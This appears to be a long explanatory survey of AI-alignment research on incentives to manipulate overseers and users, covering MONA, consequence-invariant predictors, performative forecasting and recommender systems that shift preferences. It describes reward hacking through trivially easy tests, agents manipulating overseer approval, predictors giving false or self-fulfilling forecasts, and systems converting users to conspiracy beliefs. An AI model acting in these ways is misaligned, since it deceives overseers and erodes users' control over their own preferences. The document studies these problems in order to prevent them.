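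Carey and Everitt also propose making the three conditions explicit constraints on the agent. This guarantees the result if some policy can meet them, but the designers would have to know the overseer's true utility to check vigilance and caution, and they could then tell the agent to maximise that utility instead. Carey and Everitt hope that approximations will help, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan. Carey leaves open how to give an agent a reason to tell overseers everything they need to know.

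### Training without rewarding consequences

Some designs avoid these hypothetical comparisons by not rewarding later consequences. In *MONA*, each step's reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its actual results. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write trivially easy tests, so it earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs.

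A MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer, because approval is part of its present reward. For example, it might make a poor action sound promising. It also won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a system that only predicts. It learns to estimate the probability of statements from a fixed set of data, and its training is not affected by anything that happens after people see its predictions. The data are labelled to distinguish "someone claimed that the car park is full" from "the car park is full", so that the predictor treats what people say as evidence instead of learning to imitate it. Bengio and colleagues set out what this labelling must achieve but don't yet have a finished method for it. A separate program withholds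 an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

This training is provably unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given certain assumptions about the training and how rare such predictors are. To cause serious harm despite the safeguard, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training rewards such coordination. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

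It also doesn't cover the goals of an agent that uses the predictor. A disinterested predictor could report that Ana takes the train on 40% of days without the message and 90% with it. Given those figures, her original agent would still send the message.

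## Forecasts that change the choices they forecast

A system that only makes predictions can affect what people choose, because people read its predictions and act on them. When many drivers learn that a road is clear, they take it until it is no longer clear. Publishing a forecast is an action, just as sending Ana the message about parking was.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered him in the 1950s by showing that a public forecast can be correct even after people have responded to it, if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the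 side, both running from 0 to 1, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

### An election, a bank and a hospital

Suppose that turnout in an election depends on the forecast that newspapers publish:

turnout = 0.2 + 0.6 × forecast

In a hypothetical election, if forecasters publish a predicted turnout of 80%, 68% of voters turn out, and if they publish 30%, 38% do. Turnout for a forecast x is 0.2 + 0.6x, so the only accurate forecast is 50%. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses a model of this form, in which the outcome moves part of the way from an underlying probability towards the forecast. It also covers the opposite effect, in which a forecast of near-certain victory keeps the favourite's supporters at home.

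Suppose that depositors withdraw their money if the published probability of a bank run reaches 50%, and otherwise leave it in the bank. A forecast of 100% causes a run and a forecast of 0% doesn't, so both are accurate, and anything in between is wrong. Accuracy alone gives no reason to choose one accurate forecast over the other. The 100% forecast is self-fulfilling, meaning that it comes true because someone published it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a more gradual bank run with three accurate forecasts: 10%, 60% and 90%.

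Sometimes no forecast is accurate. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Patients of one type have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast above 70% is far too high for them because it triggers the extra care, and any forecast of 70% or less is too low because it doesn't.

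A forecaster can avoid this problem by randomising. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that randomised forecasts can always match outcomes on average, and that algorithms can find them efficiently. In the hospital, a system could give five patients in seven a forecast of exactly 70% and the other two a very slightly higher one, so that only those two get the extra care. Then 5/7 × 90% + 2/7 × 20% = 70% of patients die, as predicted. But if the hospital gave everyone the extra care, only 20% would die. Perdomo warns that such forecasts are achievable but "not always desirable".

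### Stable forecasts and good ones

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The usual framework comes from the paper *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let θ be a forecasting model, D(θ) the data that results when people respond to its forecasts, and Risk(θ, D) the model's average error on data D.

- A model θ is *performatively stable* if no other model θ′ has a lower Risk(θ′, D(θ)).
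- A model θ is *performatively optimal* if no other model θ′ has a lower Risk(θ′, D(θ′)).

A stable model fits the data it brings about better than any other model does. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because people who look at the data never find a reason to doubt the model. An optimal model has the lowest error when we test each model on the data it would bring about.

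A forecast can be both stable and optimal without being the best one for the people concerned. In the bank example, forecasts of 0 and 1 both meet these conditions, with no error, but depositors would much prefer 0. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) describes a tension between forecasting outcomes accurately and steering people towards good ones.

Ordinary retraining tends to produce stable forecasts. If newspapers forecast a turnout of 80% and then publish each actual turnout as their next forecast, turnout will be 68%, then 60.8%, then about 56.5%, and so on towards 50%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves more generally that any learning algorithm converges to a stable model, or a stable mixture of models, if its average error over time becomes no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

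If several forecasts are stable, the result can depend on where the process starts. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, a first forecast just below 60% leads to 10%, and one just above 60% leads to 90%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that retraining may also never settle, or may settle on an unfair forecast.

A stable forecast can do lasting harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the model puts stem-cell transplant patients below that line, they don't get ECMO and more of them may die, which makes the model look right. If the machines later improve enough to save them, nobody finds out. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a forecast can prevent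 doctors from learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. When doctors stop treating a patient who would have died anyway, the death can't show whether the forecast was right.

### Why accuracy can reward a more predictable future

A forecaster that gives its honest probability q for a yes-or-no event can expect a squared error of q(1 − q). This is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance, 0.09 for one with a 10% or 90% chance, and zero for one that is certain. A forecaster that can influence the event may therefore score better by making it more predictable.

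Suppose the newspapers score their turnout forecast voter by voter, counting each person as 1 if they vote and 0 if they don't.

| Published forecast | Turnout | Expected squared error per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The expected error is 0.25 − 0.2 × (forecast − 0.5)², so the only accurate forecast, 50%, gets the worst score. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves more generally that the only stable model can have the greatest possible error. Scoring the forecast against total turnout would solve the problem here, because only a forecast of 50% matches the total. This wouldn't work for a bank run, which either happens or doesn't, so there is no total to compare with the forecast.

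Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's error into two parts. If φ is the model now in use, then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

They call reducing the part before the brackets learning, and reducing the part inside them steering. Suppose the newspapers now publish a forecast of 50%. A forecast of 100% would describe current voters less accurately, with an error of 0.5 at the present turnout, but publishing it would raise turnout to 80% and cut the error by 0.3, to 0.2.

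Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem is common. They study strictly proper scoring rules, under which an honest forecast gets the best expected score if forecasts have no influence. When forecasts do have influence, under mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it gives one outcome a probability of 100%. For yes-or-no questions, special scoring rules can keep the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as we like, but only by penalising the same small error vastly more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee that closeness. The special rules for yes-or-no questions still favour the highest or the lowest accurate forecast, so for the gradual bank run they reward 10% or 90% over 60%.

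In Hudson's hospital, the best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger extra care. With that forecast, 90% of the patients die. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), which simulates such effects with breast cancer data, similarly warns that maximising a model's accuracy may lead to too much or too little care.

Retraining doesn't directly reward steering, because each update treats the outcomes so far as fixed. Hudson describes other ways steering can be rewarded. A model may search for forecasts that will score well, or developers and markets may keep the forecasters with the best records, as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. A model trained only on historical data may also start to steer once its forecasts can affect events.

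### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody saw

One remedy is to train a predictor only on forecasts that could not have influenced anyone. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein describe a possible system that picks a small share of its forecasts at random, hides them until the outcome is known, and updates the model on those alone. This resembles a path-specific objective whose default action is to release no forecast.

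In the hospital, if staff who see no forecast give no extra care, the predictor would learn to forecast a 90% risk. Publishing that figure would lead staff to give the patients extra care and save most of them, though the forecast would then look badly wrong. In the election, if turnout is 40% when the newspapers publish nothing, the predictor will forecast 40%, and turnout will be 44% once they publish that forecast. Readers would need to understand that the forecast describes what would happen if they never saw it.

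The method is slow and expensive because the model learns nothing from the forecasts that people use. It can also fail to keep the model from influencing the outcome. People who want to know a hidden answer will reword the question and ask again, and the answer they get may affect the outcome used to score the hidden forecast.

The same problem arises with a second predictor. Suppose two newspapers train their predictors this way, and depositors read both. If one publishes a forecast of 1, there will be a run whether or not the other hides its own forecast, so the other should forecast 1 too. By the same reasoning, it should forecast 0 if the first publishes 0. Either forecast can again be accurate, even though each predictor ignores its own influence. Hudson and Treutlein make this point about two AI companies forecasting the price of semiconductors.

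### Predictors in competition

A decision-maker can instead ask what would happen under each available action. The hospital would ask for the risk of death with and without extra care, and then choose. A single predictor scored on accuracy can still get a better score by giving false forecasts, because its forecasts affect which action the hospital takes, and only the forecast for that action is scored. If it reports honestly, the hospital gives extra care and the expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it reports a 95% risk with extra care and 90% without, the hospital withholds the care and the expected error is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this incentive for a single predictor.

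Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and score each one by how much it beats the others:

score = own accuracy − average accuracy of the other predictors

Making the future more predictable raises every predictor's accuracy, so it doesn't help any of them beat the rest. The decision-maker also needs a rule for when predictors disagree. In Hudson's main version, it takes the most favourable forecast for each action and picks the action that looks best.

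Suppose two predictors both give the hospital the misleading answers, so each scores 0. If one of them switches to the truth about extra care, the hospital relies on that predictor's more favourable forecast and gives the care. The honest predictor then has an expected error of 0.16, compared with about 0.72 for its rival, which reported 95%. Switching raises the honest predictor's expected score from 0 to about 0.56, so the misleading answers were not an equilibrium.

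The proof extends this reasoning. In any equilibrium every predictor expects to score 0, since otherwise some predictor could do better by copying another. If a predictor's overly favorable forecast got a worse action chosen, a rival could forecast that action honestly without changing the choice, and score above 0. If every predictor made the best action look worse than it is, one of them could forecast it honestly, get it chosen, and score above 0. Neither can happen in equilibrium, so the decision-maker always takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth, and every forecast for that action is honest.

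The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, that they reach an equilibrium, and that the decision-maker sticks to the rule. Forecasts for actions not taken may still be somewhat wrong. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor could still influence what she orders. Predicting that she won't enjoy her meal, for instance, might lead her to choose something cheap. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind can work, so designers can't expect honest conditional forecasts to arise by accident.

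Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, the model became very accurate about whichever action the user chose but less accurate about the actions overall, and the user's utility soon stopped rising. Competition prevented this, even between two slightly different forecasts from the same model, which is some evidence that the predictors needn't know exactly the same things.

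In the bank example, the newspaper could ask competing predictors what would happen if it published a forecast of 0, and if it published a forecast of 1. Honest answers would show that either forecast would come true if published, so the editors could choose the one that keeps the bank open.

### Training that takes no account of consequences

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the incentive with a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup. The player can predict accurately by saying Brazil will lose and then playing badly. LawZero, the research organisation behind Bengio and colleagues' disinterested predictor, wants to prevent this by making training "consequence-invariant".

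This restricts the training objective, the rule for updating the model, and the rule for choosing among saved versions. None of them may reward, penalise or rank a predictor because of the real, predicted or desired consequences of people using its answers. Developers may not even choose a saved version because its published forecasts proved most accurate. They may add later events to the data, but only as evidence for a new training run.

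The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats a published forecast as an intervention, so someone can ask for the probability of a bank run given do(publish 0) and given do(publish 1).

Bengio and colleagues define consequence invariance formally by imagining that someone swaps future events without altering the past or any prior probability. A consequence-invariant predictor gives the same answer to the swapped question as to the original. They prove that ideal Bayesian forecasts, which update prior probabilities on a fixed set of data, have this property. Each forecast is a ratio of prior probabilities, and the swap changes neither the data nor those probabilities.

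In one example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast sets its chance of moving right, within limits of 25% and 75%. Any forecast within those limits is accurate, so a predictor with a hidden goal could choose forecasts that steer the marker to +5. A consequence-invariant predictor can't, because any pull towards +5 would require an equal pull towards −5 from the mirror-image position. It could still hold the marker near 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on symmetry, and a calm day and a bank run are unlikely to have the symmetry required.

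Real predictors only approximate the ideal, so Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that covers imperfect ones. They sort possible predictors by their training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of error before training, and let C be the most by which training multiplies that share at any level. At every stage of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

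For instance, if at most one in a billion predictors is dangerous and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most one in a million. Nobody can calculate the real values. The inequality follows by simple algebra if C is finite, so it is useful only if C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are small but do not prove it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a dangerous predictor must make many coordinated mistakes. If a chatbot could cause serious harm only by getting 100 dangerous replies past the predictor for each of 100 users, the predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 replies. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of making them all would be 10^−20,000. But a hidden goal would make the mistakes occur together, so we can learn little from this figure about the case that worries people most. Bengio and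 colleagues call the figure only illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence.

Their argument about C bears more directly on hidden goals. Training doesn't reward such goals, so it could favour one only through some feature that happens to accompany it. This is plausible but remains an assumption. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that they are rare, but a failed search would not confirm it. The argument also assumes that the program that withholds risky answers would make even ideal forecasts safe, but many individually acceptable answers could together cause serious harm.

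### Who chooses among accurate forecasts

When several predictions would each prove accurate, a predictor that is indifferent to consequences still has to choose one. Hudson and Treutlein point out that a system that ignores its own influence may give any of them, and its users won't know in advance which. Such a predictor could cause a bank run by predicting one, though it wouldn't do so in order to reach a goal.

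Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the program around the predictor. The program must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. If the designers have listed a bank run as a harm, the program will publish the forecast of 0. It still steers people's choices, but toward an aim that people have set.

When no forecast would be accurate, one suggestion is that the program could pick the least inaccurate one. In the hospital, that is 70%, which misses the true risk by 20 percentage points, while any higher forecast misses by more than 50. With a forecast of 70%, patients would get no extra care. A safeguard that compares publishing a forecast with staying silent might not reject this one, because patients would also get no extra care if the program published nothing. The hospital would do better to ask for both the risk with extra care and the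 risk without it.

Honest answers to such questions also help people who want to steer others. A campaign that wants low turnout could ask what would happen under each published forecast, learn that a forecast of 0% would bring turnout down to 20%, and publish that forecast. The safeguard would withhold the answer only if its designers had thought to list voter suppression as a harm. Bengio and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case because the campaign, like Ana's agent, does the steering itself. If the campaign then keeps whichever predictor it has won the most elections with, it brings back the selection by consequences that LawZero's training rules out.

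## Whose preferences count when the agent can change them

A program that picks the least harmful of several accurate forecasts needs people to tell it what counts as harm. Their answer depends partly on what they have read and heard in conversation, some of which may have come from the program itself.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that researchers often overlook an AI system's ability to change what people want. The usual diagram of AI safety shows nothing influencing human evaluation, as if people's goals had no causes. Goals have biological and social causes, and a system that advises someone every day adds another. A system could therefore do exactly what people intend while they lose control over what they intend. In simulations, Mitelut and colleagues found that a truthful adviser could drastically change people's values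 even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They want designers to make people's control over their own future a separate goal, because they don't think that following people's intentions is enough to protect it.

They also say that such diagrams need loops, because people shape systems that shape people. But a diagram without loops can represent this if it has a separate node for a person's goals each day. Monday's goals affect the advice the system gives on Monday, which affects Tuesday's goals. The designers then have to decide whether the system should serve Monday's goals or Tuesday's.

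### Preferences that change during the interaction

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, states this problem mathematically. The standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's "cognitive state", written θ. This includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as their preferences, beliefs and mood. The agent's action a can change both the outside state s and θ:

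probability of what comes next = T(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, next s). We can therefore evaluate a step by the preferences the person has at the time, by those they had last year, or by those they would have had if the agent had acted differently.

A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. For example, Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories, but a system could show him material that would make him a believer. He now wants the system never to show it to him, even if he later becomes a believer, but as a believer he would want the system always to show it, even if he later stopped believing.

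Suppose the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, then adds up the scores. The first piece of conspiracy material scores −100, because Bob still has his original preferences when he sees it. Each later piece scores +100. The total is 0 after two steps, which is no better than leaving him alone, and 100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a believer.

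If Bob really dreads becoming a believer, a penalty of −100 may be too small. But if we let him increase it until it prevents the influence, we should also let Bob the believer increase his rewards until they justify the influence, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding the scores also assumes that a point means the same to both versions of Bob.

Carroll and colleagues then give an example with the same probabilities and rewards as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired. Once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she won't want it at the time. Many people would accept the nudge but object to what the system does to Bob. No rule that uses only the probabilities and rewards can treat the two cases differently.

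Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to an inaction baseline. A policy influences a person if it makes any sequence of cognitive states they might go through more or less likely than it would be if the agent did nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person. Influence in this sense includes side effects, as well as keeping someone's preferences the same when they would otherwise have changed. As with path-specific objectives, designers have to choose what counts as doing nothing.

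### Eight objectives

Designers can get a single best policy by deciding whose evaluation counts at each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to do this, using Bob and several other examples. In one example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to write, but once he lived as a poet he would hate it. In another, a reader at first enjoys clickbait more than ordinary news, but then becomes disillusioned and enjoys everything on the site less.

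The table shows what the best policy under each objective would do if Bob starts as a non-believer. The system can plan several steps ahead under every objective except the myopic one.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek | The reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Shows news, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him to write until the last step | Shows news |
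| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to write | Shows clickbait |
| Natural-shift | The person as they would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to write | Shows clickbait |
| Constrained | The person at each step, but the system may not influence their preferences | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |
| Myopic | The person now, for one step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to write | Shows clickbait until the reader is disillusioned |
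| Privileged | One set of preferences that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every set of preferences the person could have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |

The real-time objective is close to what a recommender maximises if its designers train it to increase clicks over time. It can favour influence that the person would reject before and after it happened. Suppose someone gives these rewards:

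| | The system does nothing | The system influences them |
|---|---|---|
| Original preferences | 5 | 0 |
| Altered preferences | 25 | 20 |

With either set of preferences, this person rates doing nothing 5 points higher than influencing them. But influencing them gives them the altered preferences at the next step, while doing nothing returns them to the original ones. Over three steps, doing nothing throughout earns 15, while influencing them twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system influences them only because they give higher scores afterwards.

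The final objective assumes that people judge better in hindsight. Companies do something similar when they train chatbots on ratings that people give after reading the replies. But hindsight judgments are also the easiest for a system to corrupt, and under this objective the system does better by converting Bob even if it plans only one step ahead. In Derek's case, the system pushes him to write and then stops just before the end, presumably so that he wants to be a poet again when he judges how things went.

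A system that serves only someone's initial preferences can still have reason to change that person's preferences. Derek initially prefers a life as a poet, so the system keeps him writing although he now rates each step at −10. If Bob starts as a believer in conspiracy theories, the system keeps showing them to him, and if he happens to lose his belief, it converts him again. Carroll and colleagues call Bob's case "reward lock-in". Asking Bob for his preferences again every year may not help, because as a believer he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

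The natural-shift objective lets people change as they would have changed anyway. Path-specific objectives and part of the objective in Carroll's 2022 recommender simulations work this way. Such an objective doesn't help Derek, who would have kept wishing to be a poet if the system had done nothing. The constrained objective avoids that result by forbidding all influence, which also rules out teaching or therapy that improves what people want. In most of the examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

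With the privileged objective, what the agent aims for depends on which preferences the designers choose. Some philosophers recommend using the preferences the person would have if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. Nobody is ever in that condition, so people can't report what they would want in it.

Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective in the table themselves. It first requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have. Second, no other policy that meets this requirement may be better according to one of those reward functions unless it is worse according to another. For example, suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, but either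 career is better than staying undecided according to every set of preferences Taylor could have. The system may therefore recommend either career, although the objective doesn't determine which.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this objective would often recommend doing nothing, because inaction always qualifies. Inaction always meets the first requirement, but Taylor's case shows that it can fail the second. Their practical worry still stands, because one possible set of preferences is enough to rule out a plan, and most people's possible preferences disagree more than Taylor's do. If a tutor could make a student love mathematics, but the student might instead have come to despise it, the tutor may have to do nothing.

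### Planning less far ahead

Since converting Bob pays only from the third step, designers could try to protect him by making the system plan at most two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to support this. It covers simple cases in which a person has original preferences, the agent can change them to one other set, nothing happens by chance, and the change is permanent. Let r̄ be the average reward per step over an endless future, with each step scored by the preferences the person has at the time. If, for some ε above zero,

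best r̄ after the change − best r̄ without the change > ε

then every best policy influences the person once the agent plans far enough ahead.

Changing a person's preferences loses the agent a fixed amount of reward, while the gain from the change keeps growing. Suppose the agent loses 1,000 units of reward in total by influencing the person, then earns 0.5 more at every step than it would by leaving the person alone. It recovers the loss after 2,000 steps, and a larger loss would only delay the recovery.

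But a short planning horizon can encourage other kinds of influence. A system that plans only one step ahead shows clickbait, because it doesn't account for the reader's later disappointment. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. A recommender with a longer horizon, however, might learn that it can make people addicted.

Even a single kind of influence may benefit an agent only at intermediate planning horizons. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, the agent gets a reward of 1 per step for doing nothing. If it influences the person, it loses 10 at each of the first two steps and then gets 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time. Over five steps, influence totals 4 and doing nothing totals 5. Over six steps, the totals are 10 and 6. From sixteen steps on, doing nothing is better again. The agent will therefore influence this person only if it plans six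 to fifteen steps ahead. Designers would have to know these rewards in advance to choose a safe horizon.

They may also be wrong about how far ahead their system plans. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but by predicting how long the person would keep watching during the whole session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company repeatedly retrains such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions become accurate enough, the system will end up with the same policy as one that plans the whole session. It will have learned which videos tend to lead to long sessions, including any that are long because the video changed what people want.

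### What people want to want

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that these attempts to prevent preference shifts ignore whether people welcome the shifts. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and wish they liked it. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and would like to enjoy them. If a recommender gradually won him over with good recipes, a penalty on preference shifts would count against it just as if it had made him a conspiracy theorist. Removing the system's incentive to change him wouldn't help either, because it would then have no reason to offer the recipes.

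People also care about how their preferences change. Someone might be glad to learn to like mushrooms by cooking them, but object if a company gave them the same taste through advertising they hadn't noticed. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should predict how an item will change someone and ask for their consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers about what a film contains. It could also show people what it has inferred about them, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether that is right.

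This would protect Bob, who would refuse. Derek is harder to protect because he wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy. He might well consent, and the later Derek would have to live with the result. Ashton and Franklin also warn that a recommender might first change someone's meta-preferences and then get their sincere consent to further changes. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, since walking past a fast-food restaurant may make someone want a burger without making them care less about being healthy. But they don't know how easily a system could change meta-preferences on purpose.

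The dynamic-reward model can't express a meta-preference directly because each reward function evaluates only actions and their external results. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that a reward function can also evaluate a change from one reward function to another.

Kanwal and Tran instead want designers to put limits on how a system may change people. The system would maximise its estimate of a person's well-being within these limits:

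- It may not create too much conflict among the person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- The person should not be too dissatisfied when they look back at what happened.
- It may not change their preferences too much or too fast compared with a baseline.
- It may not make their factual beliefs less accurate, where those beliefs affect what they want.
- The less certain it is about what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

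The limit on looking back has the same weakness as the final objective, because Bob the believer would be satisfied. The limit on false beliefs is the most likely to protect him.

The third limit has a formula. Let D_t be the distance, at step t, between the preferences the person is expected to have under the system's policy and those they would be expected to have under the baseline. Then

D_t ≤ δ at every step, and D_0 + D_1 + … + D_T ≤ B

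where δ and B are limits that the designers choose. Because the formula adds up the distance at every step, a lasting change uses more of the allowance than a passing one. If a system shifts someone by 0.2 and the shift lasts 100 steps, it uses 20. A shift of 1 that lasts five steps uses only 5. This makes sense for harmful influence, but it also means that a taste for mushrooms counts for more the longer it lasts.

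The baseline doesn't have to be inaction. For a teaching system, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the student with one who had a human tutor. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works badly for addiction or prejudice, where leaving someone's preferences alone may preserve the harm. They haven't tested the limits, and they leave it to others to decide how to measure preferences and what values δ and B should have.

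### Changes of mind and random variation

Any such limit requires designers to measure how much someone's preferences have changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including the number of children who depended on them, the years of life they would gain and how much they used to drink. Each session had 60 choices. Six of them came up twice in every session, in a new order each time so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions, held over up to two weeks.

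On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question about 6–20% of the time, even though nobody was trying to persuade them, and they changed it more often when the choice was harder. A company that surveyed its users before and after launching a new system would therefore find many changed answers even if the system had no effect. It would need a comparison group to measure the system's effect.

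Some participants seemed to change how they decided, for instance by considering fewer facts about the patients as time went on. Others seemed to vary at random, perhaps because they were tired or distracted. Keswani and colleagues think that an AI system should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue. But the choices alone aren't enough to distinguish the two, because someone who considers fewer facts may have worked out what matters or may be bored. Simple models trained on people's answers had error rates 5–16% higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable, and the errors grew over time for unstable participants.

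An assistant that is slow to accept that people's values have changed can slow those changes. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) study this in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, using a mathematical model of people who each have a personal assistant. V is a person's values, M is the assistant's model of those values, and E is the set of values that would suit current conditions best. At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V. Learning from experience moves V a fraction w of the way towards E. Using the assistant also pulls V a fraction α of the way back towards M, because the assistant acts on what the person used to value. The full model adds random variation and the influence of other people.

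If we leave those two out and let E move steadily by an amount v at each step, the person's values eventually follow at a constant distance:

distance between V and E = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Suppose v is 0.01 and w is 0.1. Without an assistant, the person is always 0.1 behind. With an assistant that has a pull of α = 0.2 and learns slowly, at λ = 0.05, they are 0.5 behind. If it learns ten times faster, they are 0.14 behind.

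Tomašev and colleagues conclude from their analysis and simulations that aligning an assistant strongly with a fixed picture of its user can lock in values that no longer suit the world, and that an adaptive assistant reduces this danger. They also describe a "trust trap", in which a person and an assistant may go on trusting each other while both lose touch with their surroundings, because people in their model use an assistant more when it agrees with them.

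In the model, there is a best set of values for any conditions, and people succeed to the extent that they fit in. Tomašev and colleagues say they don't mean this as an ethical claim, since resisting one's society is sometimes right. Keswani's results also show that fast learning has a drawback. An assistant that quickly accepts every change will also accept the answers people give when tired, and whatever a persuasive advertiser has just told them.

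### Keeping people's options open

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) avoids the question of which preferences to serve. Its robot considers many goals that a person might have and tries to increase how many of them the person could achieve, without knowing or guessing what anyone actually wants.

For each person and each possible goal g, the robot estimates the probability p_g that the person would reach the goal if they tried. It allows for their mistakes, their habits and what they expect others to do. The person's power, in bits, is

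W = log₂ X, where X = Σ p_g^ζ

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2 and therefore 1 bit of power. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more. If ζ is 2, someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and therefore 0 bits of power.

The robot then combines everyone's power into its own reward for that moment:

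reward = −(Σ 1/X)^η

The sum is over people, and η is slightly above 1, which discourages the robot from sacrificing people's power at one time to increase it at another. The formula also protects people who have little power. If the robot takes away someone's last choice between two certain outcomes, their 1/X rises from 0.5 to 1. For anyone else who has at least that much choice, 1/X is at most 0.5, so no increase in that person's power can make up for the loss. The robot plans for the long term but maximises "softly", choosing better actions more often instead of always choosing the best one. This is meant to limit the damage if the formula leaves out something important.

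An agent like this would gain nothing by turning Ana's driving days into train days, because it counts both journeys as possible goals. If a reserved seat makes the train more reliable for her and she can still drive, the agent would reserve one every day. But it would not use the forecast that she will probably drive when she has luggage, and the seat would be empty on 60% of days.

Heitzig and Potham tested the method in a small simulated grid where a locked door separated a person from the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. They analysed other situations mathematically:

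- The robot will often commit itself in advance, for example by labelling its buttons. It assumes that people prepare for the worst thing it hasn't ruled out, so ruling things out gives them more power.
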